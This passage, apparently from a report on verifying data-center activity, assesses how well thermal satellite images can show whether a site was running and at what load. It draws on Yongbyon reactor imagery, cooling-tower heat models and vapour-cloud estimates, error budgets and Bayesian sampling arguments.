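The true rate of false positives could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 63%. At the upper end, a stopped reactor would be more likely to give a strong signal than a running one, since running reactors gave one only half the time. This is physically improbable, but the count does not rule it out. To show that the rate is below 5%, analysts would need 59 images of a stopped reactor, none with a strong signal.

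The record of when the reactors ran is also uncertain. International inspectors have not had access to Yongbyon since 2009, so the United Nations panel, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and private analysts inferred most of it from a different kind of satellite image. Sometimes they know only that a reactor stopped in the middle of a month, which may not be precise enough to show whether it was running on the day of the thermal image. CSIS also gives no temperature at which a signal counts as strong, and does not say whether analysts graded the images before learning what the reactors were doing. An analyst who already knows that a reactor was stopped may well judge its signal to be weaker.

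### Buildings that warmed up with the season

The claim of no false positives covers only the reactors. CSIS also studied the Radiochemistry Laboratory, where North Korea extracts plutonium from used fuel, and a plant that enriches uranium in centrifuges. CSIS lists the months with strong and weak signals for both, and they follow the seasons closely:

| Months | Laboratory, strong signals | Centrifuge plant, strong signals |
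|---|---|---|
| December to February | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| March to November | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The UN panel assessed that the centrifuge plant ran continuously from at least February 2022 to February 2024. If the plant's own heat had caused the strong signals, they should have been easiest to see in winter, against cold ground, but none appeared then. If the season made no difference, the chance of all eight winter months falling among the 14 months with weak signals would be about 1 in 500.

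Sunshine on dark roofs is a much better explanation. CSIS warns that both sites have dark roofs and that the laboratory is in a valley that traps warm air, but it still treats strong signals as evidence that the plants were running. In three of its examples, from June and August 2022 and July 2023, farmland beside the river was warm too. The centrifuge plant would probably have looked much the same on those days if it had been switched off. Rescaling each image removes the average effect of the season, but a dark roof still heats up more in the summer sun than a wood or a field.

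The laboratory's record probably also contains false positives. The UN panel and the IAEA reported smoke from its heating plant from April to October 2022 and in June and July 2023, but half of the 16 strong months fall outside those periods. Some of these may reflect unreported work, but probably not all.

Data centers have large roofs and run all year, so seasonal differences in their thermal images can mislead analysts. If a site looks active in July and idle in January, the analyst should first check whether nearby warehouses follow the same pattern.

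### Looking back at the 2018 and 2019 summits

CSIS analysts also used the archive as an inspector would, by examining old images of a period that later became important. In *Yongbyon's Status during the Trump-Kim Summits*, they studied whether North Korea changed its nuclear work around Donald Trump's meetings with Kim Jong-un in Singapore in June 2018 and Hanoi in February 2019. They searched for one Landsat image from each of the seven months around each summit.

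Clouds left several months without a usable image. For the first summit, only March, April and June 2018 had usable images, so the search didn't cover the three months after the summit, when a change in policy might have appeared. For the second summit, five of the seven months had a usable image.

The UN panel reported that the older reactor was running before the Singapore meeting, but none of the three images showed a strong signal from it. It may have been off when some of them were taken, because the panel also reported short stops in March and April. From December 2018 the IAEA saw no sign that the reactor was operating, and the five images from December to May showed no strong signal either. So the Landsat images looked much the same before and during a long shutdown. The finding that North Korea paused plutonium production rests on the IAEA's evidence, and the thermal images are only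 consistent with it.

Only the laboratory at Yongbyon warmed up between February and May 2019, which is inconsistent with CSIS's finding that increasingly concentrated heat after the Hanoi meeting suggests a restart of all operations there. CSIS accepts that the laboratory's roof and the valley could explain the warming, and the laboratory had also looked warmer on 1 June 2018, when it was not fully operational. The centrifuge plant, which was running throughout, gave no strong signal in any of the eight images.

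The five images of the stopped reactor improve the earlier count a little. With no strong signal in any of the eight images, the upper limit on the false-positive rate falls from 63% to 31%. But none of the eight was taken in June, July or August, when a sunlit roof is most likely to cause a false positive.

These results may not carry over directly to data centers. A site drawing 169 MW releases about seven times as much heat as the older reactor, so Landsat should miss it less often. But the reactors warm a river, where heat shows up over a large, fairly uniform surface, and most data centers do not warm a river.

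### The Rockdale image

The clearest public evidence for data centers themselves is SatVu's image of the Rockdale Bitcoin mine. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* confirms that HotSat-1 took the image before its camera failed. SatVu claims that the image clearly shows which parts of the site are active and which are dormant.

This is a sales claim, but a plausible one. At 3.5-metre resolution, an analyst can compare one row of cooling units with an identical row beside it. If both rows have the same materials and receive the same sunlight but only one is warm, sunlight is unlikely to explain the difference. This comparison helps distinguish waste heat from the effect of roofs and paving, which no Landsat image of the site could do.

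The claim cannot be checked from the release. SatVu did not publish the date and time of the image or an earlier image for comparison, and it had no record of which buildings were drawing power. It also did not name the mine. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Rockdale is home to the Riot Platforms mine, which uses 700 MW, but that is a general figure, not a meter reading from when the image was taken.

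SatVu has a commercial reason to be confident. According to Payload, it hopes to sell such images to hedge funds and traders who want to know that a data center has started up before its owner announces it. The camera records only outer surfaces, so an analyst has to infer what is going on inside, although a SatVu vice-president told Payload that thermal images let customers see roughly what is happening underneath a structure. No thermal satellite can see through cloud, but SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* promises oversight around the clock in any weather.

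### Surface warming around data centers

Landsat evidence is thinner. Daniel Friedland and Tracey Holloway of the University of Wisconsin–Madison looked at one data center, QTS Atlanta 1, for a poster published by HAQAST, a NASA programme that applies satellite data to health and air quality. In Landsat 8 data from January to June 2022, it is visibly warmer than its surroundings, which they took as a sign of the excess heat it emits. A warehouse of the same size might look just as warm, and the poster has no control building for comparison. It also has no images from before the site opened and no load data. Friedland and Holloway present it as a first exploration.

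*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues, 2026), a far larger study that received wide press coverage, used 20 years of surface temperatures from MODIS, a NASA instrument, on a 500-metre grid. It compared the temperature at each of 8,472 data centers outside dense cities after the site opened with the average for the previous five years. It found an average rise of 2.07°C, and a rise of 1°C as far as 4.5 kilometres away.

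The comparison has no control sites, so it cannot separate the heat of servers from the warming caused by replacing a field with a roof and a car park. Judge (2026) argues that roofs and car parks alone could account for the whole rise. Judge's note, *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, was written for the Uptime Institute, which advises and certifies data centers. Judge also says that most of the sites draw only about 10 to 20 MW, although Marinoni and colleagues call them "AI hyperscalers".

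The arithmetic supports Judge. Andy Masley, in a long and angry blog post, assumed that roofs and roads are on average 20°C warmer than grass. A 500-metre pixel covers 250,000 square metres, so 25,000 square metres of new building and paving would be enough:

25,000 ÷ 250,000 × 20°C = 2°C

Masley then estimated the effect of waste heat. A 100 MW data center, much larger than most in the study, would deliver about 12.5 watts per square metre if all its heat spread evenly over the ground within 1.6 kilometres. Outdoor surfaces lose at least 10 to 15 watts per square metre for each degree they warm, so the ground would warm by only about 1°C even in this impossible case. Masley thinks 2 to 5% of the heat might reach the ground, which would warm it by 0.02 to 0.05°C.

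Roofs and paving do not fully explain the temperature rise. Builders finish them before the data center opens, but the temperature jumps in the month it opens. If roofs and paving caused the rise, it should be much smaller when measured against the previous 12 months, when many of the roofs were already up, than against the previous ten years. Marinoni and colleagues found rises of 2.03°C and 2.12°C, which are almost the same. Waste heat does not explain the jump any better, because operators usually fill a data center with servers over months or years. Masley admits having no good explanation for it.

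The smallest rise at any site was 0.3°C, so none of the several thousand sites got cooler. That is also suspicious, because ordinary month-to-month differences in weather should have cooled some of them. The cause may be a problem in the data processing, and until someone identifies it, the study is poor evidence about either waste heat or paving.

Between June and October 2025, Arizona State University researchers drove cars with temperature sensors around four data centers near Phoenix, the largest of them a 169 MW campus. The air downwind was on average 1.3 to 1.6°F (0.7 to 0.9°C) warmer than the air upwind, and they could detect the difference up to a third of a mile away. This is the most direct evidence that waste heat warms the surrounding area, though the sites' own asphalt must contribute some of the warming. The heat thins out so quickly that a satellite could detect almost none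 of it a few hundred metres downwind, so it has to be detected at the equipment.

| Evidence | Measurement | Does it separate waste heat from roofs and paving? | Metered load to check against? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SatVu, Rockdale | One 3.5 m thermal image | Partly, by comparing similar units | None published |
| HAQAST, Atlanta | Landsat, January to June 2022 | No | None |
| Marinoni and colleagues | 500 m surface temperatures, thousands of sites | No | None |
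| Arizona State University | Air temperature on either side of four sites | Partly | None reported |

None of these four sources can therefore give a rate of false positives or false negatives for data centers. Researchers could measure both fairly cheaply with the free archives if operators shared their meter readings. Images from the months between completion and opening would show sites that were finished but switched off. Testing for a false-positive rate below 5% would take 59 such images. If each site had five or six usable Landsat images in three months, eleven sites would supply that number, though somewhat more sites would be needed because images of the same roof are not fully independent. Bitcoin mines in Texas would be a good place to start. They often shut down for a few hours when electricity is expensive, so the archives may already hold images of the same roofs in the same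 season with the machines on and off.

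## Turning heat signs into megawatts

A warm cooling yard can show that a data center was running, but an analyst needs a figure in megawatts to claim that it ran at high load. To get that figure from temperature, the analyst also has to know how the cooling equipment works and how much air and water passed through it.

### Why the infrared glow misses most of the heat

Since a thermal camera records infrared radiation, it seems natural to add up the extra radiation from the warm equipment and call the total the site's waste heat. Suppose that 100 MW leaves through 5,000 square metres of fan openings, about the combined area of the 172 large fans at Microsoft's Fairwater site:

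100,000,000 W ÷ 5,000 m² = 20,000 W per m²

The documentation for an image simulator from the Rochester Institute of Technology gives the standard formula for the extra radiation from a warm surface:

extra radiation = ε × σ × (T₁⁴ − T₂⁴)

Here ε is the emissivity, σ is a physical constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸), and T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of the surface and its surroundings in kelvin. A surface at 35°C in surroundings at 20°C, with an emissivity of 0.97, radiates about 90 extra watts per square metre. That is less than half a percent of the 20,000 watts.

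The rest of the heat leaves in the air that the fans blow out. At wet cooling towers, the water vapour in that air carries most of it. Air is nearly transparent at the wavelengths thermal cameras use, so the image mainly shows the solid surfaces around it. If the load doubled and the fans moved twice as much air, those surfaces might stay at the same temperature and the image would hardly change.

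### How the Savannah River model works

American intelligence agencies have studied how to estimate the heat output of cooling towers because some plants suspected of making material for weapons of mass destruction use them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, sponsored work on a computer model at the Savannah River National Laboratory. *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)* (Aleman and Garrett, 2015) describes a version that makes this estimate from a thermal image.

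The model covers wet towers with fans. Pumps spray warm water over a structure called the fill, which spreads the water out, and a fan draws air through it. Some of the water evaporates and cools the rest. The heat that the water loses is roughly:

heat = water flow × specific heat of water × drop in water temperature

The program's inner model calculates the drop using the temperature and flow of the incoming water and the temperature and humidity of the outside air. In towers where air rises against the falling water, it divides the fill into thin horizontal slices, 49 in one example. For each slice it calculates how much water evaporates and how much heat passes into the air, and it repeats the calculation until the slices are consistent with each other. The user supplies the airflow when the fans are on, but when they are off, the model calculates the weak draught created by wind and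 rising warm air.

A running tower can look cold because its heat leaves in water vapour. In a sample run with the fan off, 44 kilograms of water a second enters the tower at 24.8°C and leaves at 23.0°C, giving up about 350 kilowatts, yet the exhaust air is at 24.6°C, 1.2°C cooler than the air outside. Each kilogram of air picks up about 6 grams of water, and evaporating that water takes far more energy than the air loses by cooling slightly. Measurements at one of the laboratory's real towers, with the fans on, also found exhaust that was on average 1.2°C cooler than the outside air.

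An image doesn't show the temperature of the incoming water, so a second part of the program, the outer model, finds it by trial and error:

1. Guess the temperature of the incoming water.
2. Use the inner model to calculate the temperature of the exhaust air.
3. Calculate the temperature that the camera should have recorded, given that exhaust and the weather.
4. Compare this with the image, adjust the guess, and repeat until the two match.

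The heat output that goes with the final guess is the estimate.

### What an outsider has to guess

The laboratory could measure nearly all of the model's inputs at its own towers, but an inspector studying someone else's site in April would have to find substitutes for those measurements.

| Input | Likely source for an outsider |
|---|---|
| Size of the tower and its fans | Sharp optical images |
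| Air temperature, humidity, wind and cloud | The nearest weather station |
| Which fans were on | Possibly colour fringes in an optical image from the same time |
| Airflow | Fan size and an assumed speed |
| Water flow | A rough estimate from the tower's area, which the program can make |
| Depth and surface area of the fill | Typical designs |
| Thickness and emissivity of the tower's top | Typical materials |

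When the fans are on, airflow is probably the most important input to the estimate. Exhaust air from a wet tower is almost saturated, so an analyst can use its temperature to calculate how much heat each kilogram carries. Multiplying that figure by the airflow gives the total heat, so a 20% error in airflow becomes a 20% error in megawatts.

In some cross-flow towers, where air moves sideways through falling water, the warm water first spreads over open trays on the roof. A camera can then record the temperature of the incoming water almost directly, and Aleman and Garrett expect more accurate estimates when the trays are visible.

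### Looking into a tower's throat

The best place to measure the exhaust temperature is the throat, the round opening where the fan turns. The throat is a deep cavity, and radiation from its walls reflects off other walls before escaping, so the opening behaves more like a perfect emitter than its materials would suggest. Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues modelled this effect in *Radiometric modeling of cavernous targets* (2007) and compared the results with infrared images taken from a helicopter over a working Savannah River tower.

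The camera's reading still needs correcting because the fan blades block part of the view and reflect the cold sky. Vapour above the tower also absorbs and emits radiation, which can shift the apparent temperature by as much as 1°C (Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues, 2008, *Apparent temperature dependence on localized atmospheric water vapor*). In later simulations that combined these effects, the corrections were roughly 1 to 9°C (Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues, 2009, *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers*).

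The Savannah River program bases its correction on 32,400 simulated combinations of tower temperature, sky temperature, viewing angle and other conditions. In an example from its manual, with air at 23°C and fan blades with an emissivity of 0.90, the formula predicts that the throat will appear 1.8°C too cool if the measurement includes the blades, but only 0.8°C too cool if the analyst can measure between them. If the blades' emissivity is 0.80 instead, the reading that includes them falls by another 1.1°C.

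That example used a helicopter camera with pixels 13 centimetres wide. A throat 5.5 metres across, like those at Google's Omaha site, covers the area of only two HotSat pixels, and at most one pixel can fit entirely inside it. The analyst would usually have to match an average for the whole top of the tower, including the solid deck and the shroud, which is the raised collar around the fan. In one of Aleman and Garrett's sample calculations, the shroud hides more than half of the throat, so the visible part makes up only 12% of the tower's top.

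Tilting the camera makes this worse. When the line of sight is more than about 45° from vertical, the shroud typically hides the whole throat, and Aleman and Garrett expect much greater uncertainty in estimates made from the deck and shroud alone. ESA lists a maximum tilt of 45° for HotSat-1. At that tilt, its pixels grew from 3.5 to 6.8 metres wide. Because the Earth's surface curves, a 45° tilt at the satellite is nearly 50° from vertical at the ground. The most tilted images in the archive can therefore show that a tower was warm, but they are poor for estimating megawatts.

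Daytime images have a different problem, because the model calculates the deck's temperature as if it were changing slowly, as it does late at night. In the morning the sun heats the deck quickly and dries off the dew, and the model accounts for neither. By day HotSat-1 used only wavelengths of 4.5 to 5 micrometres, compared with 3.7 to 5 at night. This probably reduced the reflected sunlight in its images, but it could not correct for the heating of the deck. HotSat-2's midnight images should suit the model much better than its noon images or Landsat's from 10 a.m.

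### Tests with the fans on and off

The laboratory collected data at three of its own towers, in the site's F, H and A areas. The F-Area tower has six sections, called cells, each with its own fan. According to *2004 Savannah River Cooling Tower Collection (U)*, instruments in and around that tower recorded air temperature, humidity, water temperature and exhaust speed, while helicopters took thermal images. Similar work followed at the other two towers in 2005.

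Aleman and Garrett compared the measured drop in water temperature with the drop calculated by an old version of the model, v0.0, and the new one, v1.0. They give numerical results for F-Area and H-Area. The typical error below is the average size of the individual errors, and the figure in brackets is that average as a percentage of the measured drop.

| Tower and fans | Measured average drop | v0.0 average drop | v0.0 typical error | v1.0 average drop | v1.0 typical error |
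|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Area, on | 3.18°C | 3.90°C | 0.96°C (30%) | 3.17°C | 0.60°C (19%) |
| F-Area, off | 0.81°C | 0.98°C | 0.70°C (86%) | 0.73°C | 0.53°C (65%) |
| H-Area, on | 3.55°C | 3.48°C | 0.45°C (13%) | 2.99°C | 0.77°C (22%) |
| H-Area, off | 1.31°C | 2.70°C | 1.45°C (111%) | 1.30°C | 0.69°C (53%) |

If the water flow is known, a percentage error in the temperature drop produces about the same percentage error in the estimated heat output. The new version is therefore accurate to about 20% with the fans on, but individual estimates with the fans off are typically wrong by more than half. At H-Area with the fans on, however, the old version's error was smaller, and the new one underestimated the average temperature drop by 16%.

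The new version's error is similar in all four tests, between 0.5 and 0.8°C. The percentage error is larger with the fans off mainly because the water cools so little. In a busy data center's tower, the water might cool by 5.6°C, the industry's rule of thumb, and an error of 0.7°C would be only about 12% of the heat. This assumes that the error in degrees stays the same at higher loads, which these tests did not cover.

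The larger limitation is that these tests started from measured water temperatures and weather, not from images. They checked the model's calculation from those inputs but not the step of estimating water temperature from a camera image. The laboratory also used the same measurements while developing the model, which tends to make the results look better than they would at an unfamiliar tower. The H-Area result with the fans off comes from a run that ignored the wind.

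The laboratory has also worked with satellite images. Garrett's *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing* describes how the Multispectral Thermal Imager, an American research satellite, photographed the cooling systems of five power plants. Its thermal pixels were 20 metres wide, and after about two years it had taken 10 to 33 clear images of each plant. Researchers measured water or air temperatures at the plants to calibrate the images, then used simulations to help reconstruct how warm water spread from the outlets. This is very different from estimating the load of a site whose operator has shared nothing, and the paper gives no error in megawatts.

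### Estimating heat from the size of a vapour cloud

When a cooling tower produces a visible cloud, analysts can estimate the tower's heat output from the cloud's volume, without measuring temperature from the image. More heat generally makes a larger cloud, but humid air does too, so this method also needs a model and good weather data.

Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues (2023) tested a method of estimating a cooling tower's heat output from photographs of its cloud in *Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images*. They studied a twelve-cell tower that releases 400 to 700 MW of heat at a gas-fired power plant in the southeastern United States. Eight cameras on the ground photographed the cloud from all sides at the same moment, and a neural network outlined it in each picture. Software then divided the air above the tower into small cubes, removed every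 cube that any camera showed to be clear, and added up the rest to get the cloud's volume.

The next step resembles the outer model for thermal images. The researchers started with a low exhaust temperature and simulated how the vapour would rise, condense, mix with drier air and disappear. They raised the temperature until the simulated cloud was as large as the measured one. They then calculated the heat output from that temperature and the airflow.

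Sobecki and colleagues report an average error of 6 to 12% over 289 clouds, depending on the weather data. With weather averaged from eleven airports, they estimated 343 MW of heat, 9% below the measured 378 MW. However, the choice of airports mattered more than the 6 to 12% range suggests. The average estimate was 2% too low with data from six urban or military airfields, but 21% too low with data from five rural ones. The researchers do not know why. They used the plant's own figures to tell which weather data worked best, and an outsider would not have those figures.

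Estimates from single images were much less accurate, with a typical error of 103 MW, or 27% of the average heat output, and a largest error of 118%, according to Sobecki, Deschaine and d'Entremont (2024), in *Multi-Modal Machine Learning to Predict the Energy Discharge Levels*. Most of the error comes from the gap between the air temperature and the dew point, the temperature at which the air's moisture begins to condense. An average error of 1°C in that gap changes the average estimated heat by 17%.

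Averaging more images reduces random error. When the researchers drew groups of 50 from their 289 clouds, the average error was 4.5%. But averaging cannot fix an error that affects every image in the same direction. The estimate based on the rural airports was 21% too low even with all 289 clouds.

The 2024 paper tried to improve the single-image estimates. It first ran the model 867,000 times with different values for how fast the cloud mixes with the surrounding air, which barely helped. It then trained a small neural network on the cloud volumes, weather and plant operating data. R², the share of variation in heat output that the estimates explain, rose from 0.36 to above 0.95 on cases held out of training.

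This is a large improvement, but an inspector could not rely on it yet. All the cases came from the same tower, so the network may have learned patterns specific to that tower, and the paper calls for tests at other sites. The paper also lists the exhaust temperature and the number of fans running among the plant measurements for each case, and these alone nearly determine the heat output. If the network received both, its estimates may have depended very little on the cloud.

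Measuring the volume from orbit would also be harder, because a satellite has one view at a time and the plant test had eight. *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* (2000) used camcorders at three angles around two very large towers at a nuclear plant in Georgia. The measured volumes were typically 20 to 30% larger than the simulated ones, and one was twice as large. The simulations matched the measurements less well when the clouds were small or the wind was gusty. The study concluded that the Multispectral Thermal Imager would need a large, stable cloud, two views from different angles and a visible shadow. A data center drawing 169 MW releases less than half as much heat as the average in the twelve-cell test, so its clouds would usually be smaller.

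The thermal images from Vogtle suggest that comparing dates may work better than estimating absolute power. While one reactor was shutting down, the highest infrared temperature of the cloud from its cooling tower fell with the power, as the simulations predicted. An analyst with several images of the same tower in similar weather might recognise a large drop in load even if the estimate in megawatts was inaccurate.

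### Sites that cool with dry air

Many AI data centers have no wet towers. At OpenAI's Abilene site, for example, Epoch AI identified rows of air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each. Air-cooled chillers and dry coolers produce no vapour cloud, so the volume method does not apply to them. The Savannah River model doesn't apply either, because it calculates evaporation.

The basic energy balance does carry over, in a simpler form:

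heat = airflow × specific heat of air × (exhaust temperature − outside temperature)

Without evaporation, humidity hardly matters, but the airflow and the air's temperature rise are still difficult to measure. Arizona State University reported that exhaust air in Phoenix warmed by 8 to 14°C. An analyst who assumed 11°C everywhere would overestimate the heat by 38% where the actual warming was 8°C and underestimate it by 21% where it was 14°C, even if they knew the airflow exactly.

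Measuring the exhaust temperature from space would avoid that assumption, but a chiller has no deep opening for the sensor to look into. One HotSat pixel combines the signal from several of its small fans, the metal casing and the gaps between units. If the metal's temperature is halfway between that of the outside air and the exhaust, an analyst who mistakes it for the exhaust temperature will calculate half the true heat. Dry coolers with very large fans, such as Fairwater's, reduce the mixing within each pixel but not the uncertainty about how the metal's temperature relates to the exhaust's.

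Fan control adds to the uncertainty because chillers may slow their fans at low load. If the heat and the airflow both fall by half, the exhaust is as warm as before.

No published test appears to compare satellite estimates of load with meter readings at an air-cooled data center. The closest evidence from space is SatVu's Rockdale image, which the company published without a megawatt estimate. On a much smaller scale, *Operational characteristics of residential air conditioners with temporally granular remote thermographic imaging* describes a system that uses a distant infrared camera to track the operation of home air conditioners. Such a camera can take a long series of images of the same few units, which makes changes much easier to recognise than in an archive with one image a week.

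To run the missing test, researchers would need meter readings from operators and, for the minute of each thermal image, the number of fans running, their speed, and the air temperature above them. Images at several loads would show whether the temperature of the metal follows the heat output closely enough to be useful.

### An error budget for one image

Wet towers are the better-tested case, so this example uses them. Suppose a site has a load of 200 MW and releases all of it as heat through 28 cooling-tower fans, each 5.5 metres across, the same number and size as on Google's first two Omaha buildings. A thermal satellite takes one image from nearly overhead on a clear night, when the outside air is at 15°C with 70% humidity.

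If air leaves each fan at 6 metres per second, the speed in the twelve-cell test, the 28 fans together move about 4,600 kilograms of air a second. Each kilogram must therefore carry away:

200,000 kW ÷ 4,600 kg per second ≈ 43.5 kJ per kg

The outside air contains about 34 kJ per kilogram, counting the energy in its vapour. The exhaust must contain about 77.5 kJ per kilogram, which corresponds to about 25°C for saturated air. Near that temperature, each extra degree adds about 4.3 kJ per kilogram. A reading 1°C too high therefore makes the estimated load about 10% too high, and a reading 2°C too high makes it about 20% too high.

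Every error in the table is an assumed value for one standard deviation, so the true error should be no larger than the listed value about two-thirds of the time.

| Source of error | Assumed size | Basis for the assumption | Effect on load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera and atmosphere | 2°C | ESA lists HotSat-1's sensitivity as better than 2°C; treated here as the total error | 20%, or 40 MW |
| View of the throat and mixed pixels | 2°C after correction | A guess; the corrections themselves run from 1 to 9°C | 20%, or 40 MW |
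| Airflow | 20% | A guess, with every fan at its normal full speed | 20%, or 40 MW |
| Weather at the site | 1°C in air temperature, 2°C in dew point | A guess for a nearby weather station | 7%, or 13 MW |
| Tower model | 0.8°C in a water-temperature drop of 5.6°C | The tests at Savannah River with the fans on | 14%, or 29 MW |

If the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares:

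√(40² + 40² + 40² + 13² + 29²) ≈ 76 MW

The estimate is then 200 ± 76 MW, an error of 38%. That gives a range of 124 to 276 MW, although the towers could not sustain the upper part of it if their 28 fans can remove only about 210 MW. One image of this quality would be strong evidence that the towers were removing a lot of heat, but it could not distinguish a site running at 70% of capacity from one at 100%.

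A much lower load would be easier to recognise if the fans were at full speed. At 80 MW the exhaust would be at about 18°C, 7°C cooler than at 200 MW, while the two temperature errors in the table combine to only 2.8°C. But if the operator had slowed all the fans to 40% of full speed, the airflow would also fall to 40%, and the exhaust at 80 MW would be at 25°C, the same as at 200 MW with the fans at full speed. The analyst would then report 200 MW, two and a half times the true load. The error budget omits this error because it assumes full fan speed, which is its most doubtful assumption.

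The December inspector can reduce the uncertainty by examining the towers in person. Suppose the fans have only one speed and the logs of which ones ran are trustworthy. Measuring the airflow might reduce the airflow error from 20% to 5%, and measuring how the tower performs at known loads might reduce the model's error from 14% to 5%. A thermal camera held above the throat could help halve the viewing error to 10%. Together, these improvements would reduce the total error for the April image from 76 to about 49 MW. Most of the remaining error would come from the satellite's camera and the atmosphere on the night it passed, which no later visit can measure.

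## From scattered images to a claim about months of high load

A satellite image covers a few seconds of one day, but the inspector needs to know what happened over three months. In the construction research that Goldberg and colleagues describe, annotators label a site "unknown" between the last image of one building phase and the first image of the next. A data center can stop and restart between images, so strictly speaking its state is unknown on any day without an image. But an analyst who treats the images as a sample can still estimate how much of the three months the site was running.

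### Images as a sample

Suppose a site ran for a fraction f of the period, the images were taken at random moments, and each correctly shows whether the site was running. The chance that all k images show it running is f^k. If the site ran half the time, the chance that five images all show it running is 0.5^5, or about 3%. Five positive images therefore make it unlikely that the site ran half the time or less. To rule out at the 5% level that it ran 80% of the time or less, an analyst needs 14 images, all positive, because 0.8^13 is 5.5% and 0.8^14 is 4.4%.

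| Images, all positive | Lowest share of time running that stays plausible (5% level) | Average longest stretch without an image in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 37 days |
| 8 | 69% | 28 days |
| 14 | 81% | 20 days |
| 29 | 90% | 12 days |
| 59 | 95% | 7 days |

With average cloud cover, Landsat alone supplies five or six usable images in 90 days, enough to support a claim that a data center ran at high load "more than half the time" but little more. Adding every usable ECOSTRESS image, day and night, brings the total to about 20. That is enough to support a claim of "more than 80%" of the time, if the site is large enough to show up in such coarse pixels.

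The last column matters because a developer can save a partly trained model, stop, and resume weeks later. If the operator says the site was shut for five weeks in the middle of the period, five positive images may not contradict that claim.

### Clustered days, fixed hours and missed signs

Clear skies come in spells. If 14 images come from four clear spells, and the site never started or stopped during a spell, the images amount to only four independent observations. A site that ran 80% of the time would then have a 41% chance (0.8^4) of looking busy in all 14 images.

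Fixed passing times are a worse problem, because more images from the same satellite do not solve it. Landsat passes at about 10 a.m., so its images can only show the share of mornings when the site was running. A site that ran from 8 a.m. to 8 p.m. would look busy in every image, though it ran only half the time. A few night images from ECOSTRESS or HotSat-2 are more useful than another dozen from Landsat.

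Images can also mislead. If s is the chance that an image of a running site shows a sign of operation, and p is the chance that an image of an idle site shows one anyway, then:

chance of a positive image = f × s + (1 − f) × p

With no missed signs and a false-positive rate of 10%, the chance of five positives out of five from a site that ran half the time rises from 3% to 5%, and ruling out a site that ran 80% of the time takes 16 images instead of 14. Missed signs weaken the evidence more. At Yongbyon, CSIS found a strong signal in only half of the classified months when a reactor was known to be running. At that rate, a site that never stopped would produce five positives out of five only 3% of the time. Three out of five would be a normal result for it, but at the same error rates a site that ran half the time would also produce three or more positives about 16% of the time. Five images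 are therefore weak evidence of how long the site ran, though they would be fairly good evidence if read perfectly.

### Bayes' rule for two sites

Often the inspector has a simpler question: was the site running on the dates of the images, or was it off on all of them? Bayes' rule combines what the inspector believed beforehand with how well each answer explains the images:

odds after = odds before × (chance of these images if running ÷ chance of these images if off)

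Suppose the informant's story puts the odds that the site was running at 1 to 1 before any images are considered. Each image has a 50% chance of showing a strong signal if the site is running, as at Yongbyon, and a 10% chance if it is off. The 10% is an assumption, since the eight Yongbyon images of a stopped reactor were compatible with any rate up to 31%.

Site A has five images, three positive and two blank. Each positive multiplies the odds by 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, and each blank by 0.5 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.56:

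5^3 × 0.56^2 ≈ 39

Odds of 39 to 1 mean a probability of about 97%. Site B also has five images, all blank:

0.56^5 ≈ 0.05

The probability that it was running falls to about 5%. Both results depend on the false-positive rate:

| Assumed false-positive rate | Site A: probability it was running | Site B: probability it was running |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | Over 99% | 4% |
| 10% | 97% | 5% |
| 31% | 69% | 17% |

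The starting odds matter too. If the inspector had thought the allegation only 10% likely, Site A would end at 81% instead of 97%.

The figure for Site B implies too much certainty in most real cases, because the calculation treats the misses as independent. A single fault, such as a wrong emissivity for the roof or a yard that straddles four Landsat pixels, may hide a site every time. If so, the five blanks count as one, and the probability that the site was running is still 36%. In early 2021, Beyond Parallel, the CSIS project on Korea, described Landsat images as strong indications that three reactors at Yongbyon were not operating. Given the misses that CSIS later found, that wording was too strong unless other evidence supported it.

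Error rates may also change from one period to the next. Daily NK's *Mystery at Yongbyon* reports a Landsat 9 image from 21 December 2025 in which the older reactor's building measured −5 to −6°C, colder than the neighbouring river at 0 to −1°C. The outlet nevertheless describes the reactor as operating. The river is a poor comparison, because flowing water stays near 0°C while a roof can cool with the air to well below that. Still, an analyst relying on the building's temperature would have counted this image as showing no sign of operation.

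### Running is not the same as high load

38 North's *Checks and Balances* (2016), from a website that specialises in North Korea, concluded from thermal images that throughout 2015 the older reactor had either run intermittently at low power or not run at all. Images from January to August 2016 left nearly the same two possibilities open. More images of the same kind could not show which was true, because low power and no power looked alike in them.

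Data centers pose the opposite difficulty, since a moderate load and a high one can look alike. Suppose an image has a 50% chance of showing a strong signal when the site runs at 90% of capacity, a 40% chance at 40% of capacity, and a 10% chance when the site is off. If all five of five images showed a strong signal, the odds that the site was running at 90% rather than off would rise by a factor of more than 3,000, but the odds that it was running at 90% rather than 40% would rise by a factor of only (0.5 ÷ 0.4)^5, or about 3.

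Idle servers still give off a good deal of heat. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that H100 servers at a US national laboratory drew 12% of their rated maximum power when idle. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a floor of 20 to 25%. For a site with 130 MW of IT power, this range is 16 to 33 MW, about as much heat as the older Yongbyon reactor gives off. An inspector could therefore find a site switched on and warm even though its servers were idle.

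The inspector also has to choose what counts as high. A threshold of 80% of capacity sounds natural but would clear most training sites:

| Facilities | Average load | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional servers | 48 to 58% of capacity | *Assessing the Carbon Emissions* |
| AI training | 62 to 75% of capacity | *Assessing the Carbon Emissions* |
| Large British data centers | Over 67% of peak load | *Powering the Future of AI* |
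| Large Texan data centers | Over 52% of peak load | *Powering the Future of AI* |

The first two rows are estimates that *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses to convert capacity into annual consumption. The other two come from load profiles in *Powering the Future of AI* (2026).

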